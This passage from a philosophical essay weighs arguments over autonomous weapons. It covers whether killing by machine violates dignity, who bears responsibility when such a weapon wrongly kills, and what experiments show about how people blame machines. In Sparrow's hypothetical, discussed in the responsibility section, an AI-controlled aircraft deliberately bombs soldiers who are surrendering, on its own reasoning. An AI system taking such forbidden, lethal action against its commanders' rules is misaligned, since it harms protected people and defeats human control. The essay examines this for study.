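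Skerker and two colleagues want to explain why so many people find machine killing grotesque. They suspect that the reason is how soldiers understand their profession. This explanation could be right even if soldiers are mistaken about their profession. The three do not expect to persuade people who reject their view of war, and one of them admits to finding being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

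Even if soldiers are bound by whatever terms they would reasonably accept, those terms might well allow machines. A soldier who had to choose between facing enemy pilots and facing drones that recognised surrender more reliably would have a good reason to choose the drones. Skerker and colleagues reply that nobody can give up a right to a machine, just as nobody can give one up to a toaster. But soldiers could instead allow the enemy officer to attack them with any weapon that met certain standards, and she could then use a drone as she uses a shell.

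The argument therefore depends on the claim that she cannot exercise her permission through a machine. Skerker and colleagues compare her to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and to an executive, who cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. But sending the papers to another firm would let more strangers read them, and the daughter would probably get a bad deal. The accountant may run the papers through tax software, even though the client has given up no rights to the software.

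A client who paid for an accountant's judgement might feel cheated if she learned that software had made every decision, even if her tax return was perfect. Whether she has a legitimate complaint depends on what the accountant promised. Enemy soldiers have made no promises to each other about how much of their own judgement they will use.

### Understanding what a life is worth

The claim that machines cannot understand the value of life is more plausible, at least for present weapons. Skerker and colleagues think we understand how much other people's lives matter to them by starting from our own. We know that we will die, and we have plans that we have worked for and would hate to lose. This helps explain why Heyns mentioned mortality. A drone has no plans of its own and nothing to lose, so in this respect it is worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

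Skerker and colleagues require only the *capacity* to understand death, so a veteran who no longer feels anything when he kills still meets their standard. They remark that teenagers are reckless because they think they are invincible. That is awkward for their view, since armies recruit many eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds. Most of these recruits presumably understand death well enough, but if a limited understanding is sufficient, it is harder to see what the victim gains from the killer having it.

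### Artillery, mines and clever mines

The agreement is supposed to allow ordinary weapons. When a soldier fires a gun, she picks the target. Skerker and colleagues say that a missile officer on a submarine also makes the choice to kill and can reflect on how serious it is, even though he is far from the people he kills.

Mines are harder to fit into this argument, because nobody chooses who steps on one. Skerker and colleagues grant that a simple enough device is only a means by which people kill. So an ordinary mine would not wrong a soldier in this way, but a mine that could tell soldiers from children might. Purves and colleagues accepted the same odd result in their argument about reasons.

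Skerker and colleagues consider a similar objection. A weapon is either simple, and therefore a tool, or it can follow the rules of war as well as a soldier, and must therefore be a moral agent to which soldiers could give up their right. They answer that a machine might follow the rules as well as a soldier without any moral understanding, because it misidentifies fewer targets and reacts faster. This is a good answer to the claim that such a machine must be a moral agent, but it doesn't show that the officer who sends the machine is no longer the attacker.

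They take the same view of animals, and think an enemy who deployed an army of trained dogs would wrong its victims. Perhaps he would, but the attack would still be his, just as it is the officer's attack when she sets a dog on the farmyard. If people objected to the dogs, it would probably be because dogs maul people and are hard to call off.

According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on any feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Artillery and bombs also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A crew bombing a town may know nothing about hundreds of the people in it.

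A critic's best reply is to accept the comparison with bombing and condemn much bombing too. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about long-range killing and mines, so the comparison may count against those weapons instead of excusing the drone. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that killing by machine is special. The critic can still object that autonomous weapons would bring the anonymity of bombardment into kinds of fighting where soldiers now see whom they shoot.

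### Must the killer have feelings?

In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) argues that critics beg the question if they simply assert that killing by machine is disrespectful. They need to name something people have and machines lack that would explain the disrespect. He considers emotion, since a being that feels nothing might be unable to grasp how grave killing is, but gives four reasons for rejecting this answer.

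The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher understands dignity in terms of a person's own experience of humiliation. People about to be bombed do not care whether the bomber has a pilot, so on this view the pilot makes no difference to their dignity. Lim himself has doubts about this. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man does not know that his whole life is a television programme, and the producers seem to humiliate him even though he feels no humiliation. That verdict seems right, but Truman would be outraged if he found out, and it is much less clear that a dying gunner would be outraged to learn that the drone above him had no pilot.

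Lim also doubts that soldiers in battle feel the gravity of what they are doing. Skerker and colleagues can reply that soldiers only need to be capable of feeling it. Similarly, a defendant is entitled to a judge who can understand the evidence, even though some judges don't pay attention. But the main worry about a judge who can't understand the evidence, as with Eggert's psychopathic judge, is a wrong verdict, whereas the dignity argument is supposed to hold even when the machine makes no mistakes.

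Emotions can also make soldiers treat people worse. Lim cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in 2007 mistook a camera for a gun and killed a group of people, including a Reuters photographer. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks fear may have made the camera look threatening. A critic can answer that killing in panic and killing by a machine's choice are separate wrongs, and that no one should die in either way. But an army may have to choose between them, and it isn't obvious that a man killed in panic or hatred has received more respect than one killed by a machine.

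Lim's remaining reason is that machines might come to have emotions. Animals with very different brains feel pain, and aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so feelings may not require a human body. If Lim is right, critics can still object to present drones, but they would have to give up Heyns's stronger claim that machines by their nature can never understand what killing means.

### Is there a right to mercy?

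In *No Right To Mercy* (2020), the philosopher Maciej Zając argues that most dignity arguments are really about something else, such as accuracy or the likelihood of war. He considers the argument that a machine cannot show mercy a genuine dignity argument, but a weak one. In his view, soldiers have a right not to be killed needlessly, cruelly or after they have surrendered, but no right to be spared while they are still fighting or to have the enemy think of them in a certain way.

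Part of his reason is that mercy to an enemy can harm other people. When the Confederate army was leaving Richmond near the end of the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant could have shelled the soldiers crowded on a bridge. He said he did not have the heart to, and he hoped to capture them soon. For the next week the men he had spared fought his soldiers, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

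Zając's claim about attitudes may be too strong. Suppose an employer throws away a woman's application because she is black, when she would not have got the job anyway because she lacked a necessary qualification. Many people would say he still wronged her. But the wrong lies in his contempt for her. A drone has no contempt for anyone, and the officer who sends it need not have any either.

Even if nobody has a right to mercy, the gunner might have a right to be killed only by someone who could have decided to spare him. Similarly, a prisoner may have no right to parole but still have a right to a hearing before people who could grant it. I think this is the best form of the argument, though when soldiers are shelled, nobody considers whether to spare each of them either.

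Zając acknowledges that children who fight are the hardest case for his view. He describes an American unit watching a village in Afghanistan when the Taliban sent a child of about six to spot for them. The soldiers never treated killing the child as an option, even though sparing the child put their mission and their own lives at risk. Zając replies that armies could order machines to spare children, and that a machine with no life to protect can take more risks to capture someone. His reply is convincing because the child seems to have a claim not to be killed, not just a claim to be considered by someone capable of pity. A weapon that reliably spared children would meet the first claim.

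### Soldiers and civilians

Birnbacher thought that autonomous weapons could threaten civilians' dignity but not soldiers', because soldiers are part of the fight. Zając rightly objects that one can wrong a soldier too, for instance by pretending to surrender and then shooting him. Heyns is concerned above all with the people a weapon is aimed at, who are mostly soldiers in a lawful attack.

The farmer in the barn never enlisted, and on most views he has given up none of his rights. A pilot who kills him infringes his right not to be killed, and so does an officer who kills him with a drone. The argument based on an agreement between soldiers therefore doesn't explain why the drone would be worse for *him*.

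Skerker and colleagues answer that civilians have given up something after all, because they want their own army to protect them and no army can fight without endangering bystanders. So we can model them as accepting that enemy soldiers may kill some of them as a side effect, if the harm is proportionate and the person who weighs it does so with proper reluctance. On this view, an attack chosen by a machine would wrong them even if it killed the same number as one chosen by a reluctant officer. But this attributes a lot to a farmer who may have opposed the war, or who lives under a government he never chose.

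Eggert's principle about whom to entrust with moral judgements explains the farmer's complaint better. The farmer has kept all his rights, so he can reasonably demand that somebody who understands what he would lose decide whether killing him is justified. The mortar crew can demand less, because they could stop shelling the town. But the farmer also has much more to gain from an accurate weapon than they do.

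### Respect or survival

Heller asks what difference it makes to a dead civilian whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The civilian's view before the attack is more informative. Suppose again that pilots kill a bystander in ten of every hundred strikes and drones do so in four. The farmer thinks it is worse to die by a machine's choice, and that the indignity adds a fraction *d* to the badness of death. He should prefer the pilot only if

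10 < 4(1 + *d*), or *d* > 1.5.

To prefer the pilot, a civilian would have to think the indignity of being killed by a machine one and a half times as bad as death, and hardly anyone does. If drones killed a bystander in nine strikes out of a hundred, he would only have to think the indignity more than about 11% as bad as death, and some people might reasonably prefer the pilot. For civilians, then, dignity could decide the choice when pilots and drones are almost equally accurate.

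Sparrow objects to arguments based on what civilians prefer. Some writers have claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas would rather have American drones overhead than the Pakistani army on the ground. He answers that these people face a threat either way, so their preference is coerced and is not consent. He is right about consent, since a hostage who would rather be shot than burned has not agreed to be shot. But if the strike on the farmyard is justified and the officer only has to choose how to carry it out, the farmer's preference is a good reason to send the drone, because it would be strange to give him a worse chance of living for the sake of his own dignity.

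The mortar crew's preferences are different. If they mean to go on fighting, they should prefer a pilot who might miss to a more accurate drone, which is more likely to kill them. If they mean to surrender, they should prefer whichever is better at recognising raised hands. Neither preference shows whether they care who or what decides to kill them.

So the officer may have to choose between respecting the crew and protecting the farmer's life. The crew will probably die either way, so they can object only to how they are killed. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether their own objection outweighs the lives that machines could save, but Heyns does not. On his view, the officer would have to send the pilot. If the pilot killed the farmer, the officer would have to explain to the family that she had a safer weapon but thought the men shelling the town were entitled to be killed by a human.

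## If no one can be blamed, may the choice be delegated?

If the officer sends the drone and it kills the farmer by mistake, his family may find nobody to blame. The officer chose a well-tested weapon, engineers built it carefully, and the drone is a machine. Some critics think this is reason enough not to send it. They believe an army may kill only in ways that leave someone responsible for the deaths.

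### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsibility" has several meanings, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) try to separate in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*. The farmer's death shows why this is worth doing. Suppose again that the officer had good evidence that the valley had no civilians in it, and that her drone misidentified the farmer's drainpipe as a mortar.

| Kind of responsibility | Who has it | In this strike |
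|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Anyone or anything that contributed to the death | The drone, the officer, the engineers, even the man who put up the drainpipe |
| Duty of role | People whose job was to prevent such a death | The officer, who had to check the valley, and the head of testing, who had to look for things that resemble mortars |
| Answerability | People who owe an explanation of what they did | The officer and the head of testing |
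| Blame | People who did wrong and have no good excuse | Perhaps nobody |
| Liability to punishment | People who committed a crime | Nobody, unless someone acted with criminal intent |
| Liability to pay compensation | People or institutions that owe the family money | Probably the officer's state |

The officer can be answerable without being to blame, because she may have a good answer. She could show the family the photographs that convinced her the valley was empty. If the head of testing knew that drainpipes fooled the drone and kept quiet to meet a deadline, he has no good answer and deserves blame.

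The state may owe the farmer's widow compensation even if nobody was at fault for his death, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he could not have foreseen. Eggert points out that people can owe compensation merely because they caused a harm, benefited from an injustice or belong to a particular community.

### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so Matthias thought they could not fairly be held responsible for it. Society could stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that no one would be responsible for some harms.

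In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow concluded that armies should not use machines that choose whom to kill. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other troops. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asked whom they should charge when the aircraft does it.

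He thought it would be unfair to charge the designers if they had warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. They built it to learn and make its own choices, which they no longer control. It would also be unfair to charge the commander, because her orders do not determine whom the aircraft attacks. She is in much the same position as an officer whose soldier disobeys him. And nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. If engineers built one whose suffering mattered morally, sending it to war would only replace one being whose suffering matters with another.

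Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought an army owes its enemies at least this, as an acknowledgement that their lives matter. He concluded that using the aircraft would be unethical because no one can be responsible for what it does.

The argument concerns machines that act independently enough to free the commander from responsibility, but are not capable enough to bear it themselves. Sparrow thought child soldiers are in a similar position. The argument does not cover simple weapons such as the Phalanx gun.

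### Does a just war need someone to blame?

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a reply by the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, who denied that violence is permissible only if someone can be held to account for it. Suppose a woman who is about to die of natural causes sees a gunman aiming at a child. She may shoot him, even though nobody could hold her to account if she hit a bystander. The essay answers that she could still *deserve* blame after her death. This is fair, but it means that Sparrow cannot require that anyone actually face trial.

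A harder case for Sparrow is a freak gust of wind that carries a careful gunner's shell into a barn, killing a farmer. Nobody deserves blame for the death, and nobody concludes that armies may not use artillery. If Sparrow requires someone to blame for every death, he rules out almost any war. It is much more plausible to require only someone who can answer for the death, but the officer who launched the drone can do that.

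A defender of Sparrow could say that bombing men who are surrendering is nothing like a gust of wind. A person who did it would be a criminal, and it seems wrong for an army to do the same thing through a machine without anyone being guilty of a crime. But if the aircraft is not a moral agent, it has not committed a crime, and the men's deaths are closer to the result of a terrible malfunction. The army still has to explain why it used an aircraft that could malfunction in that way, and if it has no good explanation, someone is to blame.

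### Arming a child

Simpson and Müller think the commander in Sparrow's example deserves more blame than Sparrow assigns. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. The boys were too young to be fully responsible, and Simpson and Müller assume that the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder.

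They contrast this with Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. The children may not have been fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Kony and his lieutenants certainly were. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent. For the same reason, a driving instructor who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes, even if the learner was almost competent.

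This is a good answer to Sparrow's case. A commander who sends out an aircraft that might decide to bomb prisoners has done something like arming a child. But the answer doesn't settle the careful officer's case, because her drone was competent by any reasonable test and still killed the farmer.

### Bridges and dams

For cases like hers, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. Engineers and regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, given what it costs and who will die if it fails. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, he is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroyed it, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

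Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous weapons in the same way. Governments would set a required level of reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some deaths would remain even if everyone did their job. If a robot wrongly attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, and this was the best anyone could achieve, there might be nobody to blame for that civilian's death. So they accept that there can be a gap in blame, but deny that it makes using the weapon wrong.

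This means investigators often can't tell from a single death whether anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some people hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is less safe than it should be, because that depends on how many other patients have them. Similarly, the farmer's family might have to wait for the results of a thousand other strikes to learn whether the army should have been using the drone at all.

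The standard also has to be fair to civilians on the other side, who never agreed to face autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller test this by comparing policies for 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. (They take the first two policies from the philosopher James Lenman.)

| Policy | Resulting risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
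| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduce most people's risk and raise that of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk, but some people's more | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of everyone else. The policy with 10 is unequal too, but it makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the policy with 10, because the soldiers who stay at home escape the risk and civilians face less of it than they would from human troops. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still safer with it.

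On their view, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that risk is as low as technology allows. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban." They accept that other objections might still rule out a weapon that meets both conditions.

The comparison with the dam assumes the valley would have flooded anyway. But if a government would not have gone to war without cheap autonomous weapons, the civilians it kills would otherwise have faced no risk from its army. Simpson and Müller mention this danger among the objections they leave open. An unjust war raises a similar problem. An aggressor who kills six villagers with robots can't justify himself by saying his infantry would have killed ten, since he should not have attacked the village at all.

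The Gradient's essay objects that the engineering approach would excuse too much. If an army trained its soldiers so well that they committed fewer crimes than any soldiers before them, one who murdered a prisoner would still deserve punishment. This is true, but Simpson and Müller can explain it, because the soldier chose to murder the prisoner and a bridge makes no choices. Their approach suits a weapon that pursues aims its programmers gave it, and they doubt that it would suit one that could choose its own aims. Describing a massacre as an engineering failure becomes less satisfying as a weapon's choices become more like a soldier's.

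### Finding someone at fault

Some philosophers think most wrongful deaths that autonomous weapons cause result from people's carelessness. An officer is reckless if she knows that a drone confuses drainpipes with mortars and launches it over a village anyway. She is negligent if she doesn't know this but would have if she had read the test report.

Eggert suspects that this view underestimates how independently the machines act. But an officer can know that a weapon is unpredictable even if she can't predict what it will do. If she releases it in a crowded town, she has taken a terrible risk, and being surprised by the particular deaths is no defence. Matthias is therefore too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible when nobody could have predicted what the machine would do.

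But this reasoning does not make her blameworthy whenever something goes wrong. If each strike carries a 1 per cent risk of a wrongful death, generals who order three hundred strikes can be almost sure of at least one. Officials who build a motorway can be just as sure that someone will die on it. We do not think they deserve blame for each crash if the road was worth building and they made it as safe as they reasonably could. The generals still have to explain why they thought the risk was worth taking.

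Filler goes further and argues that any gap in accountability comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This describes some armies well, such as one that buys a drone that doesn't log why it fired, or one that divides the approval of a strike among so many people that none feels responsible. But it doesn't seem true of every case. Patients sometimes die in hospitals where everybody did their job well, and a well-run army would have some deaths like that too.

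### Signing for it in advance

A commander might fill the gap by agreeing beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure based on the advance care directive, a document in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. Before sending out an autonomous system, when they have time to think, people with command authority would decide what it may do and record this in an "advance control directive".

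They would first have to get to know the system in exercises and simulations. The simulations would slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as programs that defend against cyberattacks, and speed up systems that act so slowly that people stop paying attention, such as uncrewed vessels on long underwater patrols.

The preparation probably matters more than the signature. A commander who has watched the drone mistake a drainpipe for a mortar in a simulation can foresee the same mistake in a village, and deserves blame if she ignores it. But a signature can't make her blameworthy for something she could not foresee. If a man protects his brother by confessing to a murder the brother committed, he may go to prison, but he isn't guilty. On Devitt's own account, people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, or for decisions that others forced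 on them. Both exceptions may apply to a captain whose general orders her to sign.

By signing, she can take on a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps to see that the family receives compensation. But her superiors may treat her signature as an admission of guilt. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, by the lawyer Marta Bo (2025), cites research on aviation accidents which found that people kept holding pilots responsible for flights even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer who signs for a drone could become a scapegoat in the same way.

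Eggert considers a different basis for accepting responsibility, that people who benefit from a machine should bear the burdens it creates. This works well for the owner of a car that protects its passengers by putting others at risk, but less well for an army that uses drones because they kill fewer civilians, since the civilians then benefit too.

### Blaming the army as a whole

Sometimes many people each contribute a little to a death. Imagine that a purchasing office cut the budget for testing, so the testers left out some rare objects. A training school shortened its course by a day, and the officer launched the drone at dusk, when drainpipes are harder to recognise. Each decision was defensible, but together they led to the farmer's death. Perhaps the group is to blame even though no single member is.

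Isaac Taylor argues in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that appealing to collective responsibility is of limited use, because philosophers' models of it either do not fit these cases or do not remove the problems caused by having no individual to hold responsible.

Some cases support him. An army has ways of making decisions as a body, so perhaps it can deserve blame, as Erskine thinks a state can. But an army, a software company and a firm that labelled the training images have no shared way of making decisions, so it is hard to see them as one agent. And if the army alone is to blame, nobody can send it to prison, and taxpayers would pay any fine, including some who may have opposed the war.

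In reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that some person is almost always plainly responsible for deploying a weapon, and that discussions of collective responsibility should take account of how armies work. This is convincing if he means that someone must answer for each launch, because armies already assign such decisions to particular people. But he would be wrong to say that someone is always to blame, since an officer is not to blame for a fault that no test could have revealed. Taylor and Wood could both be right if Taylor is looking for someone who deserves blame and Wood for someone who must answer for the decision.

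### Punishing the robot

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. The Gradient's essay argues that future military robots could deserve blame, and that people might have reason to punish them. A robot that works among people will sometimes do wrong, so it will need to learn from their criticism. The essay proposes "machine guilt", a mechanism that would register that the robot had acted wrongly and how seriously, then change how the robot judged similar situations. The robot would feel no pain. To blame a wrongdoer is to tell him that he did wrong and invite him to admit it, so a robot that could admit it and change would be a suitable target.

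Sparrow would answer that people can't punish something that doesn't suffer. The essay partly concedes this and uses *punishment\** to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. It argues that we make human offenders suffer to teach them, deter others or restore trust, and that it would be better if punishment\* achieved these things without suffering. Someone who still wanted the robot to suffer would have to explain why, and their wish might be mere cruelty.

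Much of what this clever reply describes is ordinary repair. Engineers already correct a model by training it on its mistakes, and no one thinks of this as justice for the victims. If three hundred drones run the same software and one of them kills the farmer, it is unclear whether people should punish\* that drone, all of them or the software. The essay even allows that engineers might design robots that improve as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, so that nobody needs to punish\* them. Blaming such robots would amount to giving them information.

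Machines may deserve some of the blame if they come to understand what they did. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the view that some AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible agents, much as companies can. A machine like that might owe the farmer's family an apology and be able to give a sincere one. But destroying one of today's drones as punishment would mainly distract attention from the people who bought it.

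### What the law requires

Most careless killing in war is not a war crime. According to Heller, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although other international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Nor has a soldier who shoots a child because he mistakes her stuffed animal for a grenade.

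Heller uses this to answer critics such as Human Rights Watch, who fear that autonomous weapons would leave war crimes unpunished. If the officer programs the drone to murder the farmer, she is as guilty as if she had shot him. If the drone mistakes his drainpipe for a mortar and nobody expected it to, no court can convict anyone, but a court couldn't convict a human pilot who made the same honest mistake either. Heller thinks a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with soldiers.

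Critics reply that so many people help to build and launch an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller answers that this can also make it easier to find someone guilty, because only one of them needs to have known of the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who launched it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. But aiding a crime normally requires that someone else committed it, and the officer committed no crime. A court might instead have to treat the programmer as having committed the crime through the officer.

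Proving who is responsible is also a problem, but it is not always harder with autonomous weapons than with soldiers. An autonomous weapon may keep a record of its orders and programming, whereas the only witnesses to a soldier's crime may be friends who refuse to testify. An officer who has already seen a weapon attack civilians unexpectedly will also struggle to claim ignorance the next time.

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a military commander is also liable for crimes she did not order if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing them and failed to prevent or punish them. This covers negligence, so it is stricter than the rule for the people who commit the crimes. But almost all lawyers agree that a drone is a weapon and not a subordinate. If nobody under her command acted with criminal intent, she had no crime to prevent.

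If one of the commander's subordinates used the drone to commit a crime, she is liable in the ordinary way. Prosecutors need not know which subordinate it was. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, an international tribunal held in 2006 that it can be enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. Civilian bosses can also be liable, but only if they knew of the crimes or consciously ignored clear information about them. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a new gap in responsibility only when a guilty person can't be identified and his group is outside any chain of command. He expects such cases to be extremely rare.

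### Bo's objection

Bo agrees that the law already leaves many wrongful deaths unpunished, but she objects to treating this as a fixed standard for judging machines. Courts have rarely tried anyone for breaking the rules on how to conduct attacks, partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to investigate the rest. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low estimate of civilian deaths, the commander thinks the estimate was sound, and both blame the result on bad intelligence. Bo expects AI to add more layers onto which people can shift responsibility.

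She also doubts that anyone can count human errors and machine errors separately. According to a report in +972 Magazine that she cites, Israeli personnel using the targeting system Lavender sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. If they approved an innocent man, the software had picked him wrongly and a person had missed the mistake, with almost no chance to catch it. Lawyers who count this as a human error will make people look worse and machines better than they are.

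Bo therefore wants lawyers to rethink the basic elements of a war crime. Courts will have to decide whether an attack that results from a weapon's failure is the user's act. She expects courts to pay more attention to people who failed to supervise a system, and to ask whether those people knew of a risk instead of whether they meant to kill. When she wrote, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such a system, so these questions were untested.

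Heller replies that the comparison with soldiers is still the right one, and that how well people and machines work together is an empirical question. He accepts that operators may trust software too much, but says they may also overrule it when it is right. If the software were accurate enough, keeping a person involved would lead to more deaths.

Bo's argument about the law seems stronger. Many countries punish drivers who kill through gross negligence, and a state could do the same to soldiers and weapons designers. But this would reduce the gap for human pilots as well as for drones, so it does not show that drones are worse. Heller is right that critics have to compare the two, but he mostly compares honest mistakes. Soldiers also commit murder, and courts can punish them for it. If software that only makes mistakes replaced soldiers who sometimes murder, fewer people might die, but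 a larger share of the deaths would have no one to answer for them.

### Fewer deaths or more accountability?

Eggert thinks this is the most serious accountability problem. Other things being equal, a world in which people can put wrongs right is better than one in which they can't, so it counts against autonomous weapons if they make wrongs harder to put right. But the weapons may also reduce the number of wrongs.

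Suppose, using invented numbers, that human troops would wrongly kill 10 people in a campaign, and that someone would be answerable for 8 of those deaths. Machines would wrongly kill 6 people, and someone would be answerable for 1 of those deaths. The machines do worse by Heller's test, because no one would be answerable for 5 of the deaths they cause, compared with 2 for the troops. But they would also wrongly kill 4 fewer people, so the test can't settle the matter alone.

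One could try to weigh the two against each other. Let *v* be the fraction of a death that is offset when someone is answerable for it. The troops then do harm worth 10 − 8*v* deaths, and the machines 6 − *v*. The troops are preferable only if

10 − 8*v* < 6 − *v*, or *v* > 4/7.

Choosing the troops means that 4 more people die, but a person can answer for each of the 7 deaths. To prefer this, someone must think that having a person to answer for a death removes more than half of what is bad about it. That is very hard to believe, because however badly the widow may want an explanation from the officer, she would surely rather have her husband back.

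Accountability is worth more than this if it also prevents deaths. Heller himself thinks prevention is the main reason to care about accountability, because soldiers who expect no punishment will commit more crimes. Engineers who never have to explain a wrongful death may stop looking for drainpipes. If the 10 and the 6 already include such effects, *v* should not count them again. If they don't, the true figure for the machines may be higher than 6, and if it is above 10, the case for using them fails.

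A rights theorist may object to adding up lives at all. On this view, each victim has a separate claim not to be killed and each family has a separate claim to an answer, and nobody can add these claims up or trade one for another. If the machines kill the farmer and nobody answers for it, the survival of four strangers doesn't give his family an explanation.

On this sum, a death also counts as less bad when someone is answerable for it, although many such deaths are murders. Most people think it is worse to be murdered than to die in an accident, partly because a murderer wrongs his victim. Eggert similarly thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm merely because the harm would be wrongful and people could then be punished or made to compensate for it. Compensation and punishment matter because people have rights, and anyone who cares about rights should care first about preventing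 their violation. She leaves open how much weight accountability should have, and thinks it may vary from case to case.

An army can also change the figures by making someone answerable for more of the deaths. This is much easier than making someone blameworthy, because the army can appoint an officer to account for each launch, keep the drone's records and let investigators see them. If these steps made someone answerable for 4 of the 6 deaths the machines caused, and nothing changed for the troops, the troops would be preferable only if *v* were greater than 1, meaning that having someone to answer for a death did more good than the death did harm.

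## How do people judge and behave when a machine makes the choice?

If nobody has to answer for the farmer's death, the officer may take less care over her next strike. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on whether people behave this way. In some, volunteers read about a machine's decision and judge it. In others, volunteers can hand a decision to a machine, and the researchers observe what they do. Opinions alone can't show that delegation is wrong, since most people may be mistaken. Behaviour matters even to someone who cares only about how many people die, because an accurate drone could still lead to more deaths if it made the people who launch it careless.

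### Blaming the pilot and the drone

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz gave volunteers a dilemma much like the officer's. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Each volunteer read that either a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent had to choose. Only 72 per cent felt comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Those who did held the machines to the same standard as the human pilot, and more than 80 per cent said that the missile should be launched. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (2021), Malle and Scheutz drew a similar conclusion from a wider review of research on life-and-death decisions.

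Volunteers, however, blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and the difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, but were less ready to see a machine that way, so being under orders did less to justify what the machine did. This fits Eggert's claim that machines lack some of the excuses people have, though it shows only that many people think so. The result also leaves out the volunteers who would not judge a machine at all, nearly half of those asked about the drone.

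An earlier experiment by Malle's group, from 2015, also found that people held robots and humans to different standards. In a version of the trolley problem, volunteers were more likely to expect a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to do so. The two results are hard to reconcile unless people's judgments depend on the scenario.

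### Does a robot know what it is doing?

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer asked whether people think a machine can have a guilty mind. Their 513 American volunteers read about "Jarvis", who spreads a fertiliser that can pollute the groundwater. Depending on the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the danger or did not. In half the stories, a dry season followed and many people fell ill. In the other half, rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

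Volunteers were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people used "knew" loosely for the robot, so they also offered milder wordings, such as that it merely "had information", but the volunteers did not prefer these. The volunteers also thought that knowingly polluting the water was about equally wrong whether the robot or the employee did it.

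Surprisingly, when people fell ill, volunteers blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that a real injury makes people look for a human who is responsible. If so, the public fills the responsibility gap by finding a human to blame, which might be unfair to that person.

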